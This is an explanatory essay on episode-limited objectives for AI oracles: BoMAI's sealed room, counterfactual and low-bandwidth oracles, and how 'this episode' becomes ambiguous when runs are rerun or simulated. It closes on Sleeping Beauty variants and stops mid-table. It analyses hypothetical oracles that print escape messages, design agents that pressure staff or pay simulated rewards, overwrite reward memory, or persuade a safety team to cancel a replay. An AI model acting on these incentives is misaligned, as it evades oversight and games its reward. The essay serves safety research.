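# Which runs count as "this episode" for an AI whose objective covers one episode

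## What is an episode-limited objective, and why give one to an oracle?

An episode-limited objective is a goal that counts only the reward an AI system receives in its current episode. Safety researchers have proposed such objectives mostly for oracles, AI systems built only to answer questions. An oracle can do harm through its answers, and researchers hope that an oracle with nothing to gain after its episode ends will have no incentive to give harmful answers.

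The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that bring high reward. Reward is a numerical score given by a person or a program. An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction, and the system receives its reward during the episode or at its end. A run is one execution of an episode, on real hardware or in a simulation.

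Suppose a haulage firm wants software to manage its warehouses, and its engineers ask an oracle to design an agent, which is an AI system that acts in the world instead of only answering questions. The oracle produces a design. An engineer reads it, tries parts of it on a test bench and enters a score between 0 and 1, and the episode ends. Some weeks later, the firm builds the agent and switches it on.

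Even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through what it prints. Armstrong and O'Rourke start from this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that at least one possible output would eventually free the oracle and earn it the highest possible reward. They point out that any intelligent reward-maximising oracle would print that output.

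In milder cases, the oracle does not need to escape. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a trusted system that predicts a company's share price will be zero. The prediction ruins the company, and the system receives full reward for accuracy. An episode-limited objective would not remove that incentive, because the episode lasts until the market has reacted. The system must also receive its reward before its answer can affect the outside world.

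### The objective in symbols

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, gave the idea an exact form. Their system is BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, where "myopic" means that the system plans no further than the current episode. At timestep *j* of episode *i*, the quantity it maximises is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<(i,j)}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\,\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')} \;\middle|\; h_{<(i,j)}\right]$$

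In this formula, *i* is the episode number. Each episode has *m* timesteps, numbered from 0 to *m* − 1, and *j* is the current one. At every timestep the system takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, *r*, between 0 and 1. *j′* runs over the timesteps that remain, so the sum is the total reward still to come in episode *i*.

The history *h* holds every action, observation and reward before the current timestep, including those of earlier episodes. The policy π is the rule by which the system picks an action given a history. The world-model ν assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the history and the action. 𝔼 stands for the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". *V* is therefore the total reward the system should expect over the rest of episode *i* if it follows π and if ν describes the world correctly. BoMAI picks the policy with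 the highest *V*, using the single world-model it finds most probable. (In some episodes a human mentor picks the actions instead, and the probability of such an episode falls towards zero as BoMAI learns.)

BoMAI can learn from the history of all earlier episodes, but the sum of rewards it maximizes stops at the end of the current episode, so rewards in later episodes don't count.

Limiting the objective to one episode can change which design the oracle prints. Suppose it can print design A, which the engineer would score at 0.9, or design B, which she would score at 0.7. If B were built, its agent would pressure the firm's staff into giving the oracle a score of 1 in each of its next ten episodes, instead of the 0.8 they would otherwise give. Under the episode-limited objective, the oracle prints A, because 0.9 is higher than 0.7. If the objective also counted the next ten episodes, A would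 total 0.9 + 8 = 8.9 and B would total 0.7 + 10 = 10.7, so the oracle would print B.

### The sealed room

An objective that covers only one episode protects nobody if the oracle can change its score by influencing the outside world before the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues address this by running BoMAI on a computer in a closed room with one human operator and one door. BoMAI acts by printing text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining timestep. Each episode also has a time limit. The next episode starts only when an operator initiates it, and the door then locks again.

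In the warehouse case, the argument that this set-up is safe is that BoMAI has no reason to choose a design based on what the finished agent will do later. BoMAI picks its actions only to raise the reward of the current episode. Its design cannot reach the warehouses until the engineer carries it out of the room, and her leaving ends the episode. By then the episode's rewards are all fixed, either as scores she has typed or as automatic zeros, so nothing the finished agent does can raise the sum that BoMAI maximises.

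These papers use "unambitious" in a narrow sense. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps the same objective and applies the word to a system for which changing the outside world is not useful as a means to reward. Such a system can still give bad answers. Cohen and colleagues concede that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that correctness counts only as far as the operator can recognise it. They regard this as a fault that designers can fix by trial and error, since a system with no outside ambitions leaves them time to try again. That seems fair for a faulty proof, but less reassuring for a faulty agent that somebody has already switched on.

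The automatic zeros also have a drawback. If BoMAI gives an answer that makes the operator hurry out of the room, such as a warning that an agent already running needs to be switched off, it loses any remaining reward. It would therefore get more reward by giving answers that keep her in the room.

Cohen and colleagues find a more serious problem with their own argument. They describe the rewards as "set in stone" when the door opens, then correct this to "set in silicon" because the rewards are stored in a computer's memory. BoMAI has to learn what its reward is. As long as nobody has tampered with the machine, the hypothesis that reward is what the operator types fits BoMAI's experience as well as the hypothesis that reward is what the memory cell ends up holding. Under the second hypothesis, an agent built next month could greatly change the episode's reward by overwriting the cell.

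To address this, they bias how BoMAI weighs its world-models. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory to predict events within an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1, so models that need more memory start with less weight. Modelling the room and the outside world together should take more memory than modelling the room alone. If that holds for every sufficiently accurate model of the harmful kind, then with a small enough β, BoMAI will, with probability as close to 1 as desired, eventually settle on a model in which an episode's rewards do not depend on the outside effects of that episode's actions.

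The result is a theorem, but it concerns the long run and depends on the memory assumption, for which the evidence is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, memory use grows with the size of the environment, but they present this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested. For the period before the theorem applies, they argue informally that BoMAI should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. BoMAI also requires far too much computation for any computer to run, so its value is as a worked-out ideal.

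### Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke had earlier proposed two designs that need no sealed room. A counterfactual oracle receives reward only when its answer stays hidden from readers. After the oracle has answered, a chance event with small probability, which they call an erasure, decides what happens. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets 0 and shuts down at once, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If there is one, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the facts and scores it. In symbols the reward is

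$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where *o* is the oracle's output, *F* is the quantity in question, and *I_E* equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring predictions under which an honest best estimate earns the most on average; minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is one example. The best output is then the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the prediction. A prophecy cannot fulfil itself in the only situation that pays.

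One experiment tested this on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i* if the prediction was hidden. If the prediction was public, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company due to make 6 made 7.8 when the network published a prediction of 6. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was hidden. Its error fell to zero on those episodes, but not on episodes with published predictions. This is the intended behaviour, but it has a drawback, because people who read the oracle's prediction learn what would have happened if nobody had read it. The network was much too simple to manipulate anybody, so the experiment didn't test whether the design would restrain a system that could.

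Everitt and colleagues redraw the scheme as a diagram of two parallel worlds, with the reward attached to the one where nobody reads the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later variant in which the erasures happen only in the world the system uses for planning. Both versions are better suited to questions whose answers a program can check, such as "How many parcels would this existing design move in a month?" A request to write the design is harder, because after an erasure nobody can read the design and build the agent, so a simulator would have to do the scoring.

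A low-bandwidth oracle gets its safety from having to pick its output from a short list of answers that the designers believe to be harmless, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". The haulage firm might let it choose among 32 designs that its engineers have vetted, which amounts to a five-bit message. The firm reads the answer and acts on it before the reward arrives, so this oracle can still gain from a self-fulfilling answer, but only from one on the list.

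Both designs fail if the oracle's objective extends to later episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an episodic reward crucial for the low-bandwidth oracle, because a system rewarded over many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that together form a dangerous message. Using several oracles in a row raises the same problem, since two five-bit answers have 1,024 possible combinations, which nobody has vetted. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore allow a second oracle only after the first has received its reward.

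The counterfactual oracle gets zero reward for an answer that people read, but that zero applies only to the current episode. If, to use invented numbers, an erasure happens once in a hundred episodes and the top reward is 1, an honest answer has an expected reward of at most 0.01. A message that persuades its reader to free the oracle forfeits that 0.01, but people will read it 99 times in 100. If later episodes count, and freedom brings a reward of 1 in even one of them, the message has an expected reward of 0.99.

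### Who says the objective stops there?

This depends heavily on the premise that the oracle's objective covers only one episode, and readers questioned that premise early. In the online discussion of Armstrong's paper, one reader imagined an oracle that answers every question with its escape message until somebody reads it. The reply was that the reward is episodic, so the oracle does not pursue long-term goals. The reader then asked why that was a reasonable assumption and how it differed from assuming that the AI will behave well. The answer was that designers choose the oracle's utility function, the quantity it maximises. In theory they can make it cover one episode, and they can train the oracle on single episodes if it needs training.

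This answer works for BoMAI, where the formula is part of the algorithm, but it is weaker for a system that acquires its aims through training. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translates Armstrong's proposal into machine learning terms, where an erasure means that the current episode has become a training example. He lists several unsolved problems, including that training may not produce a model that tries to do well only on the current episode. What the designers call an episode can differ from what counts as one in training.

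Suppose the designers succeed and the oracle maximises exactly the sum in the formula. The term *r* with the index (*i*, *j′*) must then stand for one number, which it does if episode *i* happens once, with one engineer at one keyboard. If the same episode took place twice, and the engineer typed 0.9 in one execution and 0.2 in the other, the formula would not determine which score to maximise. Cohen and colleagues number the episodes of one machine in one room, so the index *i* separates each episode from those before and after it. They mention in passing that many instances of BoMAI could share a single human mentor, but their notation has no symbol for the instance. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on people reading the second's answer, but even there each oracle has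 one reward of its own. All of these designs assume that the index *i* picks out exactly one run.

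## Why can "this episode" refer to more than one run?

An oracle is a computer program, so people can run it as often as they like. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from this fact in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, their study of how AI agents might interact. They assume that anyone with a copy of an agent's underlying computation can simulate the agent faithfully, and that an agent in a good enough simulation cannot tell that it is not in the real world. They admit that the second assumption can be problematic.

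The first assumption suits large language models well. Kovarik and colleagues suggest treating a model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its prompt (the text it starts from) and the settings that control how randomly it picks each word. The software generates its random picks from a starting number, the random seed. Someone who has all of these can reproduce the same answer on another machine, years later.

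### How an episode recurs

Suppose the haulage firm's oracle is a language model. On Monday an engineer sends it the warehouse request, it returns a design, and she scores the design 0.9. This is the original run, which the designers had in mind when they set the objective. The variations that follow are hypothetical.

The firm's software may have sent the request eight times at once so the engineer could choose among eight designs. These runs, called parallel samples, start from the same prompt but use different seeds, so the designs and their scores can differ.

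On Tuesday a disk failure wipes out Monday's score. A technician reruns the request from the log with the same seed and gets the same design, which a stricter engineer scores at 0.6. (In practice even a rerun with the same seed can drift, because two machines may add up numbers in a different order, and a tiny rounding difference can change a word.)

In June a safety team replays the request to check whether the oracle ever hides faults in its designs. A grading program sets the score, which nobody uses for training.

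A parts supplier has an AI system that forecasts the firm's orders. To predict the design, the system runs its own copy of the oracle on the request it predicts the engineer will send. It may score the predicted design, or it may not use scores at all.

Years later, the firm builds an agent from the design the oracle printed. The agent obtains the oracle's weights and Monday's log, simulates Monday's episode many times, and gives the simulated oracle a score of 1 whenever it prints that design. An agent that does this is a score-giving agent.

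An episode can also receive a second reward without a second run. The firm might enter a provisional score of 0.9 on Monday, then replace it with 0.4 after six months of trials in the warehouse. Tampering with a memory cell, which worried Cohen and colleagues, is the hostile version of this.

| Case | Weights and inputs | Random seed | Hardware and time | Who sets the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
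| Parallel samples | Same | Different | Same or neighbouring machines, same minute | The same engineer |
| Rerun from a log | Same | Same, if the log contains it | Possibly another machine, a day later | Another engineer |
| Replay in an evaluation | Same, if the team kept the old weights | Usually new | Another machine, months later | A grading program |
| Simulation by a forecasting system | Same, if the forecast of the request is exact | Either | The supplier's machines, perhaps before Monday | The forecasting system, or nobody |
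| Simulation by a paying agent | Same, if the agent has the weights and the log | The agent's choice | Any hardware, after the firm builds the agent | The agent |
| Changed record | Same run | Same run | Same run, but the stored number changes later | Whoever edits the memory |

### One history, several machines

The formula for the episode-limited objective gives no way to choose among these runs, because its terms refer to histories. In the notation of Cohen and colleagues, a history is just a list of symbols, like the list of moves in a chess game. Two games played by different people in different cities can have the same list of moves.

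A policy depends only on the history so far, so it gives each action the same probability wherever that history occurs. If Monday's run and the paying agent's simulation of it begin with the same list, no policy can favour design A in one and design B in the other. The oracle may still print different designs in the two runs, but only by chance.

The episode number *i* does not identify a single run either, because it distinguishes episodes only within one list. If the operator asks Monday's question again on Tuesday, the new episode has a higher number because BoMAI's list has grown. To repeat episode *i* itself, someone must restore the machine's memory to its state before the episode or copy that state to a second machine. The episode on the second machine is then also numbered *i*. Repeating an episode is much easier with a language model that starts each conversation with fixed weights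 and no memory, since the same prompt is enough.

Something has to connect the symbols with the physical world, and Cohen and colleagues are careful about this. They point out that the output of a world-model is not a real-world event, so it makes no sense to ask which real events caused it. To make the connection, they define a real-world feature *F* as a rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world, though not necessarily to all of them. "The score the operator has just typed" is one such feature. A world-model ν models *F* if

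$$\Pr\left(F_{(i,j)} = x \mid \alpha\right) = \nu\left(r_{(i,j)} = x \mid \alpha\right)$$

for every possible sequence of actions α, every timestep (*i*, *j*) and every value *x*. On the left is the probability that the feature really takes the value *x* after those actions, and on the right is the probability that the world-model gives to a reward of *x*. When the two always agree, maximising reward inside the world-model is the same as maximising *F* in the world.

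This definition allows for many features. Let *F* be the score that the operator types in the closed room, and let *G* be the mean of the scores in all runs of the same episode so far, wherever they take place. As long as every episode has had only one run, *F* and *G* are the same number, and BoMAI's experience fits a model of either. Cohen and colleagues do not discuss *G*, but they describe a similar relation between the score that the operator types and the score that ends up in memory.

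Their definitions also rely on there being only one BoMAI. The definitions require a feature to have a value at some moment between any two consecutive actions "taken by BoMAI". If a second copy were running the same episode at half the speed, that phrase would no longer refer to a definite interval.

### The word "this"

The designers want the oracle to maximise the reward of *this* episode. "This" is an indexical, like "I", "here" and "now". John Perry (1997) explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives* that what an indexical designates depends on both the word's meaning and facts about the occasion of its use, so it shifts with the speaker, time and place.

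Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) opens with Perry following a trail of sugar round a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, and eventually he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked into his own cart because of a new belief, which he would have put as "I am making a mess".

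Perry argues that no name or description can replace the "I" in that sentence. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" doesn't explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". The same is true of "now". A professor who has believed all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up from his desk only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

An oracle with a goal about "this episode" similarly needs to know which run it is in, even if it has a complete list of the runs of Monday's episode, with the machine, date and source of the score for each. The list would be enough if its goal were to raise the score that the engineer gives on Monday, because the oracle could look up which run gets that score.

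A later example in the same paper fits the oracle better than the shopper does. The shopper's case involves one person whom he thinks of in two ways, while the oracle's involves two or more runs and only one way of thinking of them. In the later example, Perry considers everybody who has ever noticed sugar on a supermarket floor and been ready to say "I am making a mess". These people share what he calls a belief state, which leads each of them to check their own cart. They do not share a belief, since each of them believes something about a different person. Copies of an oracle that run on the same inputs are likewise in the same state, and "this episode" can pick out a different run in each of them.

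In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Cappelen and Dever set out to show that the entire topic of essential indexicals is an illusion. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are, at least in the sense he originally meant. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* describes his answer to Cappelen and Dever as "devastating".

According to an increasingly influential sceptical view, the supermarket case is just an instance of Frege's puzzle, in which somebody thinks of one thing in two ways without realising it, as with the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information can resolve a Frege puzzle but cannot by itself resolve a puzzle about who or where one is. Even if the sceptical view is right about the supermarket, "this episode" is still ambiguous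 for the oracle, because Monday's run and the June replay are two separate events with two separate scores, not one event under two names.

### Worlds with a marked place

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes two gods who live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they might have an equally perfect view of every part of their world, and so be unable to tell where they are viewing it from. If one of them learned that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would know more than before, but he would not have learned a new fact about what the world is like.

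Lewis has an answer to the objection that the gods do lack a fact. The objection supposes a second world exactly like theirs, except that the two gods have swapped places, and says that the god on the tallest mountain may not know which of these worlds is his. Lewis replies that even if the god knew this, his world would still contain two mountains, and for all he knew he could be on either.

Lewis extends the point from knowledge to desire, which makes it relevant to objectives. His two gods find their world very good and want it exactly as it is, but neither minds which mountain is his. If one god came to want the tallest mountain to be his, he would gain a new desire, although there is no further fact about the world for him to want.

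A desire like that needs an object more specific than a whole world. Lewis found one in the work of W. V. Quine, who had considered a cat that wants to get on to a roof to escape a dog. Some possible worlds contain two such cats, one safely on its roof and the other in a dog's jaws. We can't tell whether the cat wants or fears such a world until we know which of the two cats it is. Quine suggested marking a point in space and time, in the middle of one of the cats. Lewis prefers to mark an inhabitant, and he treats a person at one moment as a separate inhabitant from the same person an hour later. A centred world is a possible world together with a marked individual and a time, like a map with a dot for "you are here".

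For the oracle, we mark a run. Suppose Monday's episode happens twice, once in the office and once in a simulation. We can compare two possible worlds, using invented scores.

| | Score in the office | Score in the simulation | Value if the goal names the office run | Value for "this episode", office run marked | Value for "this episode", simulated run marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
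| World 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Write *r_x*(*w*) for the score of run *x* in world *w*, and let *a* be the office run. The two goals are then

$$U_{\text{described}}(w) = r_a(w), \qquad U_{\text{this}}(w, x) = r_x(w)$$

A goal about the office run gives each world one value, so it ranks plain worlds and puts World 1 first. A goal about "this episode" gives World 1 the value 0.9 with one run marked and 0.2 with the other, so it can rank only centred worlds. A goal that adds up or averages the scores of all runs also ranks plain worlds, since the result is the same whichever run is marked. If the episode has only one run in each world, then *x* can only be *a* and the first two goals agree, which is why the arguments for a sealed room could be made without choosing between them.

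Goals of both kinds are coherent. Lewis asks what happens to decision theory if centred worlds replace worlds, and answers "very little". The agent still has probabilities and utilities, but over a larger set of possibilities. In his example, a man with amnesia knows he is in one of two libraries. The way out is downstairs in the first and upstairs in the second. He also knows that a second amnesiac is lost in the other library. If both men go downstairs, the result is good for him if he is in the first library and bad if he is in the second, even though both libraries are in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart.

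Kovarik and colleagues give their agents a goal of the plain-world kind. Before two agents play a game, they watch a simulation of themselves playing it, and the payoffs depend only on what the real agents do. The simulated agents don't care what happens in their simulation, because by assumption all the agents are trying to achieve something in the real world. An agent may still be unsure whether it is real. Kovarik and colleagues describe this as uncertainty only about the agent's own location, not about how the world or the simulations work, so the agent is in much the same position as Lewis's gods.

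For an oracle that maximises its reward, the designers would have to choose between the two kinds of goal. Alex Meinke draws a similar line in an online comment about AI systems that seek reward, between an "indexical, within-rollout interpretation" of a goal and one that points to something in the real world. (A rollout is a run.)

### How alike must two runs be?

Whether two runs belong to the same episode depends on how much of their histories must match. In the rerun from Monday's log, the second engineer typed a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.9. Cohen and colleagues' notation includes the reward in the history, so the two complete histories differ in their last entry. The rerun is a second run of the same episode if the histories need only match up to the oracle's answer, but it is a different episode if the rewards must match too.

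The stricter standard is no use to an oracle that has to choose an answer, although it makes clear which score is meant by giving all runs of an episode the same reward by definition. A policy can only use the history before the action, which is the same for a run that will end with a score of 0.9 and one that will end with 0.6. Worse, if a score of 0.9 is part of what defines the episode, no choice of design could have raised or lowered that score, so the oracle has nothing to maximise.

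Runs with different answers should also count as the same episode. Some of the eight parallel samples might print design A and others design B. To choose between them, the oracle needs to compare what A and B would earn in the same episode, which it could not do if these samples were different episodes. It therefore makes sense to define a matching run as any run in which the system receives the same inputs as in the original up to the moment it answers. For BoMAI, those inputs include any rewards from earlier in the same episode.

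Even this standard can give surprising results when every prompt begins with the date and time. If the engineer sends Monday's request again on Tuesday, the new run no longer matches, because its prompt has a different date. A rerun from the log still matches, because the log contains Monday's date. A paying agent's simulation also matches if the agent copies the date.

The main set-up in Kovarik and colleagues' paper shows that runs can fail to match even when no agent can tell whether it is real. In that set-up, the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they act, and so do the agents inside it. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device does not simulate any further. At 1%, a game involves 100 runs on average, 99 of them simulated. But agents at different levels see different numbers of simulations below them, so no two runs in the same game have the same inputs,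 and under a strict standard none of the simulated runs matches the real one.

The runs must also be of the same system, and this condition is vaguer. The safety team in June might use a version of the oracle that has had more training since Monday, or a compressed copy with rounded weights. The supplier might use a small network that imitates the oracle's designs without running the oracle. Strictly speaking, none of these is the same system, but a compressed copy that prints the same design for 999 requests out of 1,000 seems much closer to being the same system than the imitation does.

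Lewis faced a similar problem with counterparts, his term for the individuals in other possible worlds who stand in for a person because they resemble that person. He held that the balance of similarities and differences varies with context and is never fully determinate, and he accepted this. Such indeterminacy is harder to accept in an objective that a machine has to maximise. If a paying agent runs a million simulations of Monday's episode with slightly rounded weights, whether the episode has one run or 1,000,001 depends on how similar a run must be to count.

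## What does each reading count, and when do the readings disagree?

Suppose the haulage firm has settled which runs match Monday's episode. That still leaves open how the oracle should count their rewards. It could count only the reward from the run in the office, or it could sum or average the rewards from all the matching runs. The best design to print may depend on which method it uses.

Call the reward of the original run *r*₀, and suppose there are also *N* simulated matching runs with rewards *r*₁ to *r_N*. Each *r* stands for the whole reward of one run, and a rerun from a log counts as a simulation for this purpose. The five readings extend the episode-limited formula to several runs, in ways that Cohen and colleagues do not discuss:

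$$\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{original}} &= r_0 \\
U_{\text{update}} &= \sum_{i=0}^{N} u_i\, r_i \\
U_{\text{total}} &= \sum_{i=0}^{N} r_i \\
U_{\text{average}} &= \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N} r_i \\
U_{\text{own}} &= \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_i\, r_i
\end{aligned}$$

The original-run reading excludes every simulation. In the update reading, *u_i* is 1 if the reward from run *i* is used to train the system and 0 otherwise. The total reading adds up the rewards of all matching runs, and the average reading divides that sum by the number of runs. In the own-run reading, *c_i* is the oracle's credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, that it is in run *i*. These credences add up to 1.

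Of the five readings, only the own-run reading ranks centred worlds, so under that reading an oracle that does not know which run it is in has to use an expected score.

The update reading is close to what researchers usually mean by a reward-seeking AI. The essay *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* defines on-episode reward as the reward that reinforces the model's current action. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis of the goals that training might favour, describes a strict version, in which the AI wants a high value for the number used in stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights. If that AI found a bug that let it overwrite this number, it would do so even if the reward in the log stayed low. So for the update reading, *r_i* has to be the number that training uses, which may not be the one the engineer typed.

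An objective could also count the reward of every run of the same weights, in any episode. That objective is no longer episode-limited, because it would count next week's question about delivery routes in addition to Monday's request. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* classifies it as beyond-episode reward-seeking and regards systems that have it as essentially schemers, which behave well in training to gain power later.

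The total reading doesn't go this far, because it counts only runs with the same inputs. But it sets no time limit, so a matching run can take place ten years after the original. It also counts many more runs when the inputs are generic. If a thousand firms send the same undated one-line request to the same model, each of their runs matches all the others.

### A sound design and a paying agent

Suppose the oracle can print either a sound design or the design of an agent that will reward it in simulations. The engineer would give the sound design a reward of 0.9 and the agent's design 0.8. Once the firm has built the agent, the agent simulates 99 matching runs and gives each a reward of 1. The developers train the oracle on the original run, and nobody trains it on the simulations. These invented numbers leave out the chance that the firm never builds the agent or that the agent never gives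 the rewards.

| Reading | Sound design | Paying agent's design | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original-run | 0.9 | 0.8 | Sound design |
| Update | 0.9 | 0.8 | Sound design |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.8 + 99 = 99.8 | Paying agent's design |
| Average | 0.9 | 99.8 / 100 = 0.998 | Paying agent's design |
| Own-run | Open | Open | Depends on the oracle's credences |

The own-run scores remain undetermined because the oracle cannot compute them without a credence for each run. The paying agent's design scores higher on both the total and average readings, but the margin is 98.9 on the total reading and only 0.098 on the average.

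### When the readings agree

In ordinary use, the choice of reading may make no difference. Suppose the number of matching runs is fixed, and all of them have the same expected reward, *q*(π), when the oracle follows policy π. Each of the five formulas is a weighted sum of the rewards. Write *w_i* for the weight on run *i* and *W* for the sum of the weights. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

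$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \sum_{i=0}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{E}[r_i] = q(\pi)\sum_{i=0}^{N} w_i = W\,q(\pi)$$

*W* is 1 for the original-run, average and own-run readings, and *N* + 1 for the total reading. For the update reading, it is the number of runs used in training, which must also be fixed. As long as *W* is positive and the same for every policy, a policy with a higher *q* also has a higher expected *U*, so every reading that counts at least one run ranks the policies in the same order.

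If the firm always takes eight parallel samples and one engineer scores them all by the same standard, an oracle that maximises the total will choose the same policy as one that maximises the score of a single sample. A harsher grader on some of the runs need not change this. If the engineer on Tuesday takes 0.3 off every score, whatever the design, each policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

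The readings disagree when the AI's answer changes the number of runs, or when it changes the rewards in some runs differently from those in others. Either can happen without an agent offering rewards to influence the answer.

Suppose the firm's auditors rerun any unusual answer nine times and score each rerun as the engineer would. An ordinary design earns 0.9 in a single run. An eccentric design earns 0.5 in the original run and in each of the nine reruns, for a total of 5. An oracle with the total reading would print the eccentric design in order to trigger the reruns. An oracle with the original-run, average or own-run reading would print the ordinary design, because every run of the eccentric design earns only 0.5.

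That result depends on where the zero of the scale is set. If the firm subtracts 1 from every score, the best possible score is 0, as it is when a prediction is scored by minus the squared error. The ordinary design then totals −0.1 and the eccentric one −5, so the total reading favours the ordinary design. The same shift reverses the case of the paying agent, because 99 simulated rewards of 0 add nothing. The sound design now totals −0.1 and the paying agent's design −0.2. The shift doesn't change the ranking under the original-run or average reading, since it lowers both designs' scores by 1. Under the total reading, whether an extra run is worth having depends on the choice of zero, which designers might think of as a mere convention.

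Now suppose the number of runs is fixed but the graders differ. The safety team replays every answer once in June. A plain design gets 0.9 from the engineer in the original run and 0.5 from the safety team's grading program in the replay, while a showy design gets 0.7 and 1. The plain design scores higher on the original-run reading, but the showy one scores higher on the average reading (0.85 to 0.7) and the total reading (1.7 to 1.4). The total and average readings always rank designs the same way when the number of runs is fixed, because the total is then the average multiplied by a constant.

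If the number of runs can vary, maximising the average and maximising the total can favour different actions. Suppose a note attached to the plain design would persuade the safety team to cancel its replay. The note would raise the average from 0.7 to 0.9 but lower the total from 1.4 to 0.9. An oracle would therefore have a reason to write the note if it maximises the average, but a reason to leave it out if it maximises the total.

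The agreement result does not cover some goals. Redwood Research also describes AIs that want their reward to be high relative to the rewards of other runs on the same input. The training method GRPO could favour this goal because it compares several answers to one prompt, so an answer that sabotaged the others' rewards would come out ahead. If the goal is *r*₀ minus the mean of the other rewards, the weights add up to zero. When every run has the same expected reward, every policy then has an expected score of zero, and the oracle has no reason to choose a good design over a bad one.

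### Sleeping Beauty and her copies

The number of runs can also depend on chance, which is enough to make the readings disagree even if the oracle's answer doesn't affect that number. The clearest example comes from Stuart Armstrong, who later helped devise the counterfactual oracle. He worked out what people should do if they have copies of themselves and care about those copies in various ways.

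*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) starts from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her on Monday only. After tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell these awakenings apart. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong finds that how much she should be willing to pay depends on how she values her other awakenings.

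Let the price be *x*. If Beauty adds up the gains of all her awakenings, a tails week brings her 2(1 − *x*) and a heads week costs her *x*. Her expected gain is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x$$

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she averages over the awakenings in a week, the expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, and her limit is £1/2. The online discussion *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* contains the same two calculations. One contributor calls the solution trivial in these cases, because everybody involved has the same utility function and their decisions are linked, so there is effectively only one decision to make.

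Beauty's answer doesn't change how often she wakes, and in a given week the coupon is worth the same at every awakening. The two limits still differ because the coin determines both the number of awakenings and the payout. Adding up the gains gives double weight to tails, when the coupon pays. Similarly, if an oracle doesn't know how many matching runs there will be, the total reading gives extra weight to the possibilities with many runs.

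Armstrong also describes a Beauty with no interest in anyone's wellbeing, who serves a cause such as enhancing shareholder value. The profits from both awakenings go to the cause, so she too pays up to £2/3. An oracle with the original-run reading also has a goal that doesn't depend on which run it is in, but that goal counts only one run. The equivalent Beauty would serve a cause that receives only Monday's profits. Monday comes once whichever way the coin lands, so she would pay up to £1/2.

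A selfish Beauty, who doesn't care about her other copies, is the closest match to the own-run reading. Armstrong finds selfishness considerably harder to define than altruism. To show why, he uses a variant in which nobody exists at first and a coin toss determines whether one or two people are created, in separate but identical rooms. Heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both.

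A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about the person labelled "Sleeping Beauty", so she values a world with only Snow White at zero. A psychologically selfish one cares about herself if both exist, but if only one exists she cares about that person, even if that is Snow White, because the two are psychologically identical. The table shows what each kind of Sleeping Beauty counts as her gain when everyone who exists buys the coupon at price *x*.

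| Preferences | Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists (probability 1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | £2/3 |
| Average | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |
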